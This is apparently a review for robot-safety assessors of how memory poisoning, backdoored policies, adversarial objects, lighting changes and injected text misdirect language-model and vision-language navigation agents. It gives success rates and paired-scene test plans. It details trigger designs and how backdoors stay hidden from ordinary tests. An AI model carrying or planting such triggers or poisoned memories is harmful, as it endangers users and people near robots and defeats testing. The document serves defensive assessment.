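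In MPBench, ASR is the share of attacks that get the hostile instruction into memory, and it averaged 50.46%. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those stored instructions that influence the agent's behaviour in a later session, and it averaged 41.05%. Because this RSR covers action as well as retrieval, multiplying it by the ASR gives the share of all attacks that influence later behaviour.

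The last column below shows the result of multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the products. Multiplying the two headline averages instead gives about 21%, which does not describe either of the agents tested.

| Agent | Stored (ASR) | Influences a later session, if stored (RSR) | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% |
| HERMES | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

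Both agents ran the same model, so the gap probably comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and reads its memory only when the model searches it. The results might differ with another model, and in some tests the researchers gave the agent the hostile content directly instead of having it find the content with a tool.

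A high storage rate can also be misleading when comparing attacks. On OpenClaw, the type of attack that reached memory most often (67.89%) rarely affected a later session once stored (13.79%). Explicit commands reached memory much less often (18.25%) but, once stored, affected a later session more often (44.23%). When both steps are counted, the two types succeed at similar rates, 9.4% and 8.1%.

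*MemoryDojo* measures retrieval and action separately, and uses "RSR" for retrieval alone. Under its basic attacks, the memory systems A-MEM and Graphiti stored at least part of the hostile content in over 98% of runs. A-MEM then retrieved it in 89.8% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33.4%. When either system retrieved it, the agent acted on it in about 23% of tasks. Changing how A-MEM retrieves memories would therefore help more than a small improvement to how it stores them. The risk also accumulates over a run. With A-MEM, the attack affected 21.0% of later tasks but 45.7% of whole runs.

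*AgentPoison* (Chen et al., 2024), an earlier attack, achieved an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each of three agents. Hostile entries made up less than 0.1% of the memory or knowledge base, and ordinary performance fell by no more than 1%. But this attacker writes the entries directly into the store, and a trigger in a later request then makes the agent retrieve them. The 80% figure therefore leaves out the storage step and cannot be compared with MPBench's 50.46%.

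### How much of this applies to a navigator

No published test appears to have measured how a navigation agent's routes change after hostile content is planted in the memory it keeps between tasks. The closest result may be AgentPoison's, since one of its targets was a driving agent, according to Li and colleagues. A similar risk to a navigator that stores places, routes and past successes has to be argued step by step.

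The **storage** step probably transfers well. The sticker experiments already showed that a false label can enter a robot's map through its camera, and many navigators save their experience automatically. The agent in *Dream to Recall* (2025) keeps the instruction, the places it observed, its views and its actions from each episode. Saving everything leaves even less of a barrier than HERMES has. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) also found that altered images in the long-term memory of agents that handle text and pictures had an average ASR of 61.6%, although it did not test navigation.

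**Retrieval.** The rates from software agents are of little use to an assessor here, because a navigator looks things up differently. An email assistant typically searches for notes that resemble the current request, whereas a navigator may look up the current room or target. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a navigator, CMMR-VLN, that retrieves stored images and text when it navigates repeatedly. A false entry about the hall could be retrieved every day, while one about the guest room might stay unused for months.

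Stored positions can strongly affect where a robot goes. In *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026), a simulated robot reached its target in 58.3% of trials with a memory that held object coordinates, compared with 10.0% using ReMEmbR, an earlier memory system. If correct coordinates help that much, false ones could presumably do considerable harm. The robot was also poor at confirming what it had found, declaring success too early in 20 of its 25 failures.

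Unlike an email assistant, a navigation agent has some protection against false memories because it can check them against what it sees, such as when a remembered chair is missing. This helps only if the agent goes to look, and a false record that the study is empty would discourage it from going there.

A successful attack may also affect later tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that an agent can store the outcome of an attack as legitimate experience. If a robot stops at the wrong object and records a success, that record makes the same mistake more likely next time. HTCE would be particularly exposed if the robot judged its own success, because it gives a recorded success more weight than several sightings. The effect could also spread through a fleet. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026) takes a memory that answers questions with positions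 to drive to and extends it to robot fleets.

None of this supports giving a navigator MPBench's 21%, or any other figure. It does give good reason to run the test.

### Testing the three steps on a robot

The assessor can start by writing a false record directly into a copy of the robot's memory, for example that the last chair search succeeded in the bathroom. The assessor then runs more tasks and counts how often the robot retrieves the record and how often the record changes the robot's route. In a separate test, the assessor places a false cue in front of the camera and measures how often such a record enters memory.

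The results of these two tests should not simply be multiplied, because an agent may rewrite what it stores. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that software agents retrieved hostile text 93.1% of the time when it was placed directly in memory, but 77.9% of the time when the memory system had processed it first. At least some runs should therefore follow the same record from the camera to the later route.

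Those runs need both a nearly empty memory and a well-used one. In *MemoryDojo*, one system retrieved hostile content in 55.66% of later tasks, but only 7.94% when its memory held about 50 earlier conversations, and the attack then no longer affected any of the later tasks. A new robot may therefore be easier to mislead than one that has worked in the building for a year.

The comparison should also include records that are merely out of date, since furniture moves and doors close without any attacker. *MemoGuard* (2026) offers a way to create them by changing the layout, the robot's resources or the available viewpoints in ordinary corridor-inspection tasks, so that a past experience still looks relevant but no longer applies. If the robot follows an outdated record as readily as a malicious one, its main weakness is that it doesn't check old records, and a filter that looks only for attacks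 won't fix that.

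## Testing a trained policy for hidden triggers

A robot with an accurate map and a sound memory can still have a backdoor in its policy, like the one that sends it to the front door when a certain vase is in view. Better checks on old records won't help with this kind of fault.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a study of policies that learn from rewards, sets out two aims for a backdoor attacker. With the trigger present, the policy should take the attacker's chosen action, however severe the consequences. Without it, the policy should perform about as well as one that nobody has tampered with. If the attacker achieves the second aim, ordinary test scores can't separate the two policies. Let $q$ be the share of test episodes in which the trigger appears:

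$$SR_{measured} = (1-q)\,SR_{clean} + q\,SR_{trigger}$$

Suppose a policy completes 66% of tasks without the trigger and none with it. If the trigger appears in one test episode out of 200, the measured success rate (SR) is 0.995 × 66%, or 65.7%. That drop is much smaller than the normal variation between two runs of the same agent. Most test sets won't contain the trigger, so $q$ is 0 and SR doesn't drop.

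Navigation makes hidden triggers harder both to use and to test for. A simple backdoor in an image classifier responds to a fixed pattern that the attacker pastes into the picture, but a robot's view of a trigger changes as it moves. If the trigger is a vase, the robot may first record it as a few pixels at the end of the hall, then half hidden by a door frame, then from above. The robot's other inputs change too. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR scanner. The attacker tried to make the robot turn, stop or drive straight at an obstacle by placing a printed patch on the floor. The attacker could alter what the camera recorded but not the LiDAR readings, which differed on every approach.

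When the attacker trained the policy on a single fixed patch, the trigger worked in 43.4% of trials. Training on a range of related patches raised this to 83.5%, and the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of ordinary trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Leaving out simulated changes in scale and lighting lowered the trigger's success rate to 56.7%. A tester who shows the robot a suspicious pattern once, from one angle, could therefore easily miss a backdoor.

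### A yoga ball that stops the robot

The IPR attack (He et al., 2024) was the first backdoor in vision-and-language navigation (VLN) to use a physical object as its trigger. It is named after the three training phases it corrupts: imitation learning, pretraining and reinforcement learning. He et al. tested partial versions of the attack on the agent HAMT, with a yoga ball as the trigger, and found that each phase contributes something different.

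| Training | Clean SR | Clean SPL | Attack success rate (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 56.1% | 54.1% | – |
| Imitation with stop examples | 57.3% | 54.9% | 75% |
| The same, with unbalanced pretraining | 40.1% | 37.6% | 2% |
| The same, with balanced pretraining | 56.0% | 53.8% | 100% |
| Followed by ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.5% | 61.3% | 73% |
| Followed by altered reinforcement learning | 66.2% | 60.1% | 100% |

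In the imitation phase, the agent copies demonstrated routes. He and colleagues pasted the ball into some of the views and changed the correct action for those views to "stop". This alone produced an ASR of 75%. They trace the attack's failures to the image encoder, which turns each picture into a list of features. The encoder had never learned to distinguish the ball, so it produced similar features for views with and without it.

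The pretraining phase changes the encoder itself, moving the features of any view containing the ball towards those of the written word "Stop". With this objective alone, the encoder gave nearly every view the same features, and the agent could neither navigate well nor recognise the ball. He et al. then added a second objective that kept the features of ordinary views close to their original values. This restored normal navigation and raised the attack success rate to 100%.

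Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for reaching its destination, which conflicts with stopping at the trigger, a ball along the way. Training with ordinary rewards improved navigation by about ten percentage points and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 73%. When He and colleagues also rewarded the agent for stopping at the ball, the ASR returned to 100%.

An ordinary test would have caught only the unbalanced version, which barely worked as an attack. The finished backdoored agent had a success rate of 66.2%, no worse than the 65.9% of a HAMT agent trained the same way without a backdoor. However, it ended its runs an average of 5.85 m from the goal, compared with 3.70 m for the clean agent. This figure may be a misprint, because the distance was close to normal with the other two triggers, a wall painting and a door. If it is right, the agent's failures were much worse than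 one would expect from its success rate, which is a good reason to compare several measures.

Rewording the instructions did not get the robot past the ball. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% when the instructions described only the destination, when they stressed walking past the object, and when they came from another dataset with a more detailed style. The ASR was 97% when the ball was pasted into 99 routes through unfamiliar buildings.

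The door is the most worrying trigger for a tester. Homes have many doors, yet the agent with the door backdoor completed 65.9% of ordinary tasks, so it can't have been stopping at every door it passed. It presumably responds to one particular door, or to doors very like it, in which case a tester who tried other doors would miss the backdoor. He and colleagues left the building containing the trigger out of their clean tests, so those scores also don't show how the agent behaves elsewhere in that building.

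The only hidden behaviour tested was stopping. A robot that halts in a factory can hold up production, but halting takes only one wrong decision. The results don't show that a yoga ball could make a VLN agent travel through several rooms to a place the attacker has chosen.

### A trigger that starts a longer plan

Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, planted a backdoor that carries out a plan over several steps. Their agents are vision-language models (VLMs) that control a simulated household robot, which moves between rooms and handles objects. At each step the VLM receives the user's request $q$, a text history $h_t$ of earlier actions and their results, and the current image $v_t$. The backdoored policy $\tilde{\pi}$ then follows one of two policies:

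$$\tilde{\pi}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t) = \begin{cases} \pi^{benign}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t) & \text{if } t < \hat{t} \\ \pi^{attack}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t) & \text{if } t \ge \hat{t} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the first step at which the trigger is in view. By design, the change lasts even if the robot turns away. Since the VLM receives no earlier images, the text history probably keeps the plan going once the object is out of sight. An assessor could check this by clearing the history halfway through the plan and seeing whether the robot returns to its original task.

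In one simulated environment, VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger was a knife, and the robot was supposed to abandon its task and put the knife on the sofa. In the other, EB-ALFRED, the robot was supposed to pick up a vase and drop it. Successful attack runs took nine steps on average.

Zhan and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they gave the VLM examples of ordinary tasks and of the attacker's plan. In the second, contrastive trigger learning, they used pairs of images with the same request and history, where only one image contained the trigger object. They trained the model to prefer the attacker's action over the ordinary one only when the trigger was present. They made each pair by replaying the robot's actions in the same scene with the object removed.

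| Environment and model | Clean SR without backdoor | Clean SR after stage one / both | ASR after stage one / both | False activations after stage one / both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGibson, Qwen2-VL | 17% | 10% / 18% | 47.6% / 77.9% | 7.0% / 0% |
| OmniGibson, InternVL3 | 19% | 11% / 23% | 46.5% / 74.1% | 50.0% / 0% |
| ALFRED, Qwen2-VL | 32% | 17% / 34% | 40.2% / 59.2% | 22.5% / 0% |
| ALFRED, InternVL3 | 24% | 16% / 26% | 69.0% / 80.8% | 81.3% / 0% |

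After the first stage, an alert developer might have noticed that the agents were worse at ordinary tasks and that some wrote about seeing a knife or vase that wasn't there. The second stage removed both signs. A customer choosing between the finished agents by their scores would have picked the backdoored one every time, but its leads were only one to four points, which could easily be chance with 100 test scenarios.

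The ASRs were probably calculated only over runs in which the agent saw the trigger. If they covered all 100 trigger scenarios, they would be whole numbers, as the SRs are, but one is 77.9%. In a later test, Zhan and colleagues put knives in places where the training had never put them, such as bathrooms, gardens and garages, and the backdoor activated in 92.3% of cases. They describe 27 tasks, but 92.3% matches 24 out of 26 and no count out of 27, which fits the same explanation. The 95% interval for 24 out of 26 starts at about 75%, so the backdoor seems to work in unfamiliar places, but the exact rate is uncertain.

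A trigger can activate a backdoor without the attack succeeding. In ALFRED, most failed attacks never started, often because the vase was small or partly hidden. In OmniGibson, the robot sometimes started the attack but failed to reach or grasp the knife. A version of the Qwen2-VL agent trained without the first stage distinguished scenes with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, yet completed the attack in only 58.1% of cases. A tester who checks only where the knife ends up would miss many activations, so the log should record the first action that departs from the task.

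*BEAT* (ICLR 2026) is limited because all its tests took place in simulation and the OmniGibson images had boxes drawn around the objects, which makes a trigger easier to recognise. In ALFRED, which had no such boxes, a partly visible vase could still activate the backdoor.

### Words, scenes and retrieved knowledge

Some robots use a language model to plan from a written description of their surroundings. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, tested three backdoor attacks on such planners, mostly in driving tasks. In all three, the attacker fine-tunes a model to contain a backdoor and publishes it for others to download. The attacks differ in how the trigger later reaches the model.

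In a word-trigger attack, the attacker adds an unusual phrase to the request while the system is running, which requires access to the system's inputs. The attack success rate was 100% for all three models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2) on both driving datasets.

When the trigger is a scene, such as a grey bin by the road, the attacker only has to arrange some objects. The attack success rate averaged 78.2% but ranged from 36% to 100%. Jiao and colleagues also measured false alarms in scenes that resembled the trigger without matching it. Both extremes came from PaLM2, which had a 100% success rate with 42% false alarms on one dataset, and a 36% success rate with 2% false alarms on the other.

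This trade-off can help a tester. In GPT-3.5, a crude version of the scene backdoor had an ASR of 94% and a false alarm rate of 96%, so almost any similar scene would have exposed it. After training with near-miss examples, the false alarm rate fell to 12%, while the ASR fell only to 78%. Testing with rough approximations of a trigger will therefore find a crude backdoor but may miss one trained with near-miss examples.

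Some planners retrieve stored experience that resembles the current situation. The attacker adds a record that is factually correct but contains the trigger words. When the planner meets a similar scene, it retrieves the record, and the words activate the backdoor. The attack success rate was between 95.2% and 100% for a rare, very specific scene. It was 35.5% for a more general one because the planner often retrieved something else, though the attack succeeded whenever the planner did retrieve the record.

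Such a record would pass a memory audit that looks for false entries, since everything in it is true. It would also do no harm with an untampered planner. An assessor who tests the memory with one model and the policy with an empty memory could therefore pass both, even though the complete system is dangerous.

Jiao and colleagues also tested household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, where the hidden behaviour was to put a knife on a bed. The attack success rate was 100% for word triggers, 85% for scene triggers and 100% for triggers in retrieved knowledge. None of these planners worked directly from camera images, so the scene results show that a model can react to a described situation. A robot's own perception might describe that situation differently each time.

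### Poisoning a policy from inside one home

The attackers in these studies control the whole training process, but in federated learning an attacker may control only a few of the homes that train the shared policy. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, tested this with 61 simulated houses, five of them malicious. In each round, twelve houses, on average one of them malicious, trained copies of the policy, and a central server combined the copies.

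In the malicious houses, the attacker added a noise pattern to some views and trained the policy to move towards it regardless of the instruction. This is more flexible than making the robot stop, because an attacker could mark out a route with several patterns. In unfamiliar Room-to-Room (R2R) buildings, the attacked CLIP-ViL agent chose the marked view in 85% of the steps where one was present, compared with 5% for an agent trained without the attack. When no pattern was present, the attacked agent's success rate was 52.2%, compared with 53.4% for the other agent.

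These ASRs are measured per step. If an attacker needs four marked steps in a row, and each works independently 85% of the time, the whole detour succeeds in $0.85^4$, or 52%, of attempts. The other agent, EnvDrop, had a per-step rate of 68%, which gives 21% for four steps.

The server can't simply reject unusual updates, because houses differ so much that honest updates look unusual too. Two established defences, Bulyan and FLTrust, made the attack more successful than plain averaging did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Bulyan did so because it discards honest updates by mistake, which gives the malicious ones more influence.

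Their own defence, prompt-based aggregation (PBA), is based on how the policy connects words to images. Honest training strengthens the link between a phrase such as "walk along the corridor" and the view it describes, while malicious training disturbs that link by teaching the policy to ignore the phrase. PBA adds two short lists of adjustable numbers at the point where the policy combines text and images. Every house starts each round with the same lists and returns its trained versions. The server compares the directions in which the numbers changed and combines only the updates from houses where those directions are similar.

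| Dataset and agent | No attack | Plain averaging | PBA | PBA, adapted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 5% | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 5% | 85% | 76% | 80% |
| RxR, EnvDrop | 8% | 66% | 41% | – |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 9% | 73% | 49% | – |

PBA kept ordinary navigation at about its normal level and worked better than the other defences against this attack, especially on RxR, a larger set of routes with longer instructions. But with an ASR of 41%, the backdoor is still serious. The last column shows results for an attacker who knows about PBA and returns the original lists unchanged, which cancelled PBA's whole benefit for EnvDrop on R2R. With ten or more malicious houses out of 61, the ASR approached 100% under every defence.

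Zhang and colleagues used noise added to the whole image as their trigger, and they acknowledge that this is not a real object seen from several positions. Their experiment shows that a few homes can plant a backdoor in a shared policy, but it does not test whether the backdoor could respond to a real object, such as a vase.

### Choosing what to vary

A test plan that covers only objects and phrases would miss several known kinds of trigger. *FlowHijack* (2026) activated backdoors in a real robot arm using everyday conditions, such as an open drawer or a person in the background wearing a watch. These triggers add no unfamiliar object to the scene, so an inventory of the room's contents would be the same with and without them.

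Some triggers never appear in the camera image. Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026), in *StepTrigger*, trained the planner of a simulated four-legged robot to head toward a stand-in for a person after walking over a patch of small stones. The trigger was the pattern of pressure on the robot's feet. The planner chose the harmful target in 61 of 80 test examples with the patch, 6 of 80 with other unusual contact, such as rubbing against a wall, and 1 of 80 ordinary examples. Each example tested a single planning decision, not a complete journey. All 124 trigger examples in the published dataset were also used for training, so it is unclear where the 80 test examples came from.

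The trigger in *Silent Sabotage* (2026) is a particular sequence of the robot's past actions. The attacker writes the trigger rule into the model's standing instructions and does not change the weights, so a tester should read those instructions before starting a long series of trials.

A backdoor can also require two conditions at once. In one attack in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the robot must start in a certain pose while its camera images carry a faint pattern. The training data includes examples with only one of these conditions, paired with normal actions, so that neither triggers the backdoor alone. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a driving attack that needs both a certain wording and the sight of a dog. Tests that change one condition at a time would miss these backdoors, as they would the paired triggers in *VIRUS*.

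| What to vary | Example in the flat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, including the exact ones in the building | The painting and doors already in the hall | He and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues |
| Object states and people | A drawer open or shut; a visitor with and without a watch | *FlowHijack* |
| Wording of the request | The same errand in several styles, with unusual phrases added | Jiao and colleagues |
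| Retrieved records | The real memory in place of an empty one | Jiao and colleagues |
| Floor surface | A doormat, a thick rug, grit near the entrance | *StepTrigger* |
| Recent actions and starting pose | Different turns before entering the hall | *Silent Sabotage*; *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* |
| Two of these together | The vase with each style of request | *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*; *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* |

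These tests are best run in a scan of the building where the robot will work. If the attacker trained the backdoor on a photograph of a painting in its hall, a simulator that contains only other paintings will not activate it.

### Comparing paired scenes

The method that Zhan and colleagues used to train their backdoor also works well for finding one. If two scenes differ only in one object, and the robot has the same history in both, a difference in behaviour must come from the object or from chance. For each suspected trigger:

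1. Build the scene with and without the object, and replay the same actions in both until the object would first come into view.
2. Let the policy take over. Log the first action that differs, then continue to the end of the task, because a hidden plan may take many steps.
3. Repeat both runs several times to see how much the policy varies by itself.
4. Put a harmless object of similar size in the same place.
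5. Run a policy from an independent source through the same scenes.
6. Change the distance, angle, lighting and visible part of the object, and start again.

The fourth and fifth steps are necessary because a sound policy also reacts to objects, such as by driving around a ball. Suppose the tester runs 40 pairs with the vase. The policy under test stops early in 31 scenes with the vase and 4 without it, while the independent policy stops early in 6 with it and 4 without it. The vase is associated with 27 extra stops in the policy under test and 2 in the independent policy. If a cardboard box in the same place has almost no effect on the policy under test, the tester should investigate the vase itself.

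The TurtleBot3 results suggest roughly how many placements to try. If a backdoor activates in 43.4% of sightings, and the sightings are independent, the chance of activating it at least once is 43% with one placement, 90% with four and 97% with six. Views from nearly the same spot don't count as separate placements.

The tester should run each scene along a fixed route past the object, as He and colleagues did, and again with the robot steering itself, to learn what the robot does after it sees the object.

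Testing every combination of object and phrase quickly makes the plan too large. With 100 objects and 50 phrases, plus the options of no object and no phrase, there are 101 × 51 = 5,151 conditions, or 30,906 runs with six placements each. Putting 20 objects in each scene covers all 100 in five scenes. Adding an empty scene and keeping the same phrase options gives 6 × 51 = 306 conditions. If a scene causes odd behaviour, the tester removes half the objects, then half of the remainder, until one is left. Crowded scenes can hide a small trigger behind other objects, so the most likely objects should also be tested in scenes of their own.

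A large search will raise false alarms. If a tester tries 300 harmless objects and flags any difference that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about 15 of them will be flagged. The remedy is to retest those objects in new scenes rather than raise the threshold until none are flagged.

### What a clean result cannot prove

Suppose a tester tries 300 objects drawn at random from a large collection, and none changes the robot's behaviour. If the tests never miss an active trigger, the 95% upper limit on the share of triggers in that collection is about 1%. A collection of 10,000 objects could therefore still contain about 100 triggers, and the attacker needs only one. A sensible attacker would also choose an object that testers don't usually try.

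The limit also doesn't apply to conditions outside the collection. A policy that ignored 300 objects on a smooth floor may behave differently on gravel, and one that ignored them during ordinary requests may respond to one of them when the request contains a certain phrase. More runs of the same kind would lower the 1% but would not test these other conditions.

The result is most useful when the tester is concerned about specific objects, such as the paintings and doors in photographs of the building. A complete set of paired scenes can then give good evidence that those objects don't activate a backdoor under the tested conditions. This evidence applies only to the weights tested. A policy that keeps learning from other people's homes can acquire a backdoor in its next update, so the tester has to repeat at least the most important scenes before each new version goes onto the robot.

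## Testing how images, objects and text steer a sound policy

An attacker can misdirect a policy that passes every test for hidden triggers by designing what the robot sees or reads, without changing the policy's weights. Some of these attacks need only a printed note. Others need access to the policy's weights, a copy of the building or access to the robot's software, so an assessor can conclude little from a success rate without knowing which of these the attacker had.

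### An altered sofa

*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) altered one piece of furniture in a simulated building and measured the effect on HAMT. In the AdvOF study, the altered objects put wrong labels into a map. HAMT has no such map and picks each move directly from the images, the instruction and its history, so the altered furniture directly affects which move it picks.

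In this white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's weights and a 3D model of the building, and uses them to calculate how changing the colour at each point on the object's surface would affect the probability of the move the attacker wants. The object keeps its shape, and a fixed limit keeps its colours fairly close to the originals. The attacker doesn't know what instruction the robot will receive or how it will approach, so the software chooses the colours using several routes past the object, and the test uses a new route.

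In each test, software led the agent along the correct route to the object and then let it steer itself. Yang and colleagues ran two separate attacks, one to make the agent stop at once and the other to send it along a route to a different destination.

| Outcome | R2R, unaltered | R2R, attacked | RxR, unaltered | RxR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop attack: agent stops at once | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
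| Route attack: agent stops at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Route attack: agent passes that destination | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Route attack: agent completes the user's task | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

R2R has 273 route-attack cases, so these percentages correspond to 225 completed tasks without the attack and 147 with it. Arrivals at the attacker's destination rose from 10 to 59. At least 78 tasks that were completed without the attack therefore failed under it. Even if all 59 arrivals came from those tasks, at least 19 of them ended somewhere neither the user nor the attacker had chosen.

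### Why disruption is easier than control

As with the yoga-ball backdoor, stopping the robot takes only one wrong decision, which the robot can't correct because stopping ends the episode. To steer the robot to a chosen room, the attacker must control several decisions in a row, including the last one, when the object may be out of sight.

Suppose a route takes three decisions. At each one, the robot makes the attacker's choice 50% of the time, the correct choice 40% of the time and some other wrong choice 10% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the robot follows the attacker's whole route in $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of runs. It makes all three correct choices in $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, of runs, so the other 93.6% contain at least one mistake. A real agent can sometimes turn back, which lowers both the 12.5% and the 93.6%, but the gap between them remains large.

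The experiments fit the explanation that the object has to keep working as the robot moves past it. In a smaller test, about 4% of runs ended at the attacker's destination when Yang and colleagues prepared the object for a single viewpoint, and 19% did when they prepared it for three viewpoints in succession.

On RxR, the attacked agent passed the attacker's destination in 78.74% of runs but stopped there in only 20.47%. RxR routes average about 10.5 steps, compared with 6.1 in R2R, and the attacks required the agent to stop after four to six steps. Yang and colleagues think training had taught the agent not to stop so early. Testers should try a stop attack at several points along the route, because one that fails at step 5 may work at step 10.

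The 21.61% could be higher with a longer search for the right colours, which raised the arrival rate in the smaller test from 19% to 27%. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The object had to fill at least 40% of one of the agent's views, the agent had trained in the same buildings, and the attack wasn't tested with a real sofa. Larger objects worked better, and mentioning the object in the instruction made no clear difference. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) misleads object-search agents with patches attached to ordinary objects, which would be easier to reproduce in a real room than a repainted sofa.

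### Learning from behaviour alone

An attacker without the agent's weights can't calculate which colours to change, but can try a change and watch what the agent does. *AdvNav* does this by adding a smooth pattern of light and dark, like haze or dust on the lens, to every image in a run. After each run, it scores the pattern, keeps the changes that did the most damage and varies them for the next round.

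Whether the robot failed is a poor guide for this search, because most early patterns change nothing. AdvNav therefore also measures how close the robot came to a mistake. At each step it takes the probability $z^{sec}$ of the most likely wrong move, subtracts the probability $z^{opt}$ of the correct one, and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_t^{sec} - z_t^{opt}\right)$$

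Suppose the robot gives the study door a score of 0.55 and the bathroom door 0.40. The bathroom score minus the study score is −0.15. With a certain pattern, the scores become 0.50 and 0.47, and the difference shrinks to −0.03. The robot still enters the study, but the attacker has learned that the pattern is worth developing.

Most of the attack's advantage over random search comes from these probabilities. In a smaller test on HAMT, a random search made the agent fail in 23.40% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Guidance from the final route alone raised this to 30.85%, the probabilities alone to 45.74%, and both together to 47.87%. A developer who runs the policy on a server can therefore make this particular attack harder by returning only the chosen move rather than its probabilities.

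The main test compares AdvNav with three simpler changes to the images, each tuned with the same number of attempts. MapGPT appears twice because it ran on two vision-language models (VLMs).

| Change to every image | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Dark patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Grainy noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
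| AdvNav's haze | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

Against HAMT, AdvNav clearly beats grainy noise. Against MapGPT, the noise already achieves most of the effect, so the 87.30% is due more to the agent's fragility than to the attack's design. Among the simple changes, covering part of the image hurts HAMT most, while MapGPT suffers more from changes to the whole image. A tester who tried only one kind of change could therefore rank the agents in the wrong order.

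MapGPT was tested on 165 instructions, compared with 2,349 for HAMT, and its results without an attack seem to have varied between runs. With Qwen3-VL, the attack success rates (ASR) of 48.60% and 58.76% fit only 52 failures out of 107 tasks and 57 out of 97. If ASR counts only tasks that succeeded without the attack, the agent completed 107 tasks in one clean run and 97 in another, so part of the measured damage is ordinary variation.

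AdvNav also prepares a new pattern for each instruction, so the results don't show that one pattern would work across many instructions. The search took about 217 seconds per instruction on a single graphics card, so a developer could test 200 instructions in about 12 hours.

### Dirt, darkness and broken sensors

Haze in an image can also occur naturally, so before blaming an attacker, the assessor needs to know how the agent copes with ordinary faults such as a dirty lens. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) measures this by testing seven navigation agents with eight camera faults, such as blur, spatter, low light and lost frames, and four depth-sensor faults, such as the missing readings that glass produces. For each agent, it reports the share of the clean success rate that the agent kept, averaged over the faults.

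VLFM, the system from the chair search, kept 94%. NaVid and Uni-NaVid, which rely on colour video alone, kept 62% and 64%, but on a different task, following RxR instructions. Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's result partly to its design, which separates depth-based mapping from the VLM.

None of this shows that VLFM would resist a poster, because spatter falls at random, while an attacker searches thousands of patterns for the most harmful one. The ordinary faults are most useful as a control. If a smear on the lens lowers success as much as AdvNav's haze does, the developer should fix the camera or the training before working on defenses against an attacker.

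### Switching the lights

Attacks that change the lighting need neither strange textures nor access to the images. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested two trained policies, SPOC and FLaRe, in simulated homes with one adjustable light. In the constant mode, the attack searches for the brightness that most disrupts a run and keeps the light at that level throughout. In the switched mode, it starts from that brightness and, at each step, turns the light on or off if doing so would make the robot turn further from its goal.

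| Lighting during object search | SPOC | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|
| Random constant brightness | 23.23% | 12.20% |
| Constant brightness chosen by the attack | 60.38% | 47.27% |
| Up to three switches, chosen by the attack | 65.09% | 47.88% |
| Unlimited switches at random moments | 85.85% | 47.88% |
| Unlimited switches at chosen moments | 96.23% | 52.73% |

The figures are ASRs among searches that succeeded in normal light. SPOC's 96.23% is the most striking, but it depends on unlimited switching. The same number of switches at random moments reached 85.85%, so the exact timing matters less than the attack's name suggests, and SPOC seems to cope badly with flickering light in general. When the attack is limited to three switches, which a person could make by hand at the wall, the ASR is 65.09%, hardly above that of the constant mode.

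The two modes require different access. Anyone who can run the task repeatedly can find a harmful constant brightness. To time the switching, an attacker must know the robot's position and heading and how it would move with the light on and off, which in practice requires a copy of the policy. Someone who has taken over a building's automatic lighting might be able to switch the light fast enough, but would still need that copy.

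Some of the failures are probably due to chance, because the search ends at the first failed run and Li and colleagues didn't rerun the clean searches as many times. They also tested SPOC at brightness levels from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with 200 searches each, and found that success varied by almost ten percentage points without a steady trend. If the 21 results were independent and the true success rate was about 50%, chance alone would spread them over about 13 points. Reusing the same 200 searches should narrow that spread, but an assessor would need to repeat the test at the worst level before calling it a weakness.

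A sweep like this is still a good first test for a real building because it needs no attack software. The assessor can run the same errands under four lighting conditions: open blinds, ceiling lights, a single lamp, and a light that goes off halfway through.

### Hostile text in the request

The PINA attack uses text instead of images. Liu and colleagues add text to the navigation request and revise that text over many rounds, guided by the navigation scores and the changes in a second language model's predictions.

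The attack success rate (ASR) was 75% for the indoor agent, whether it ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 100% for the outdoor one. Liu and colleagues then added a simple defence, a reminder of the original goal before each instruction, and the indoor ASR with GPT-3.5 fell to 68.8%.

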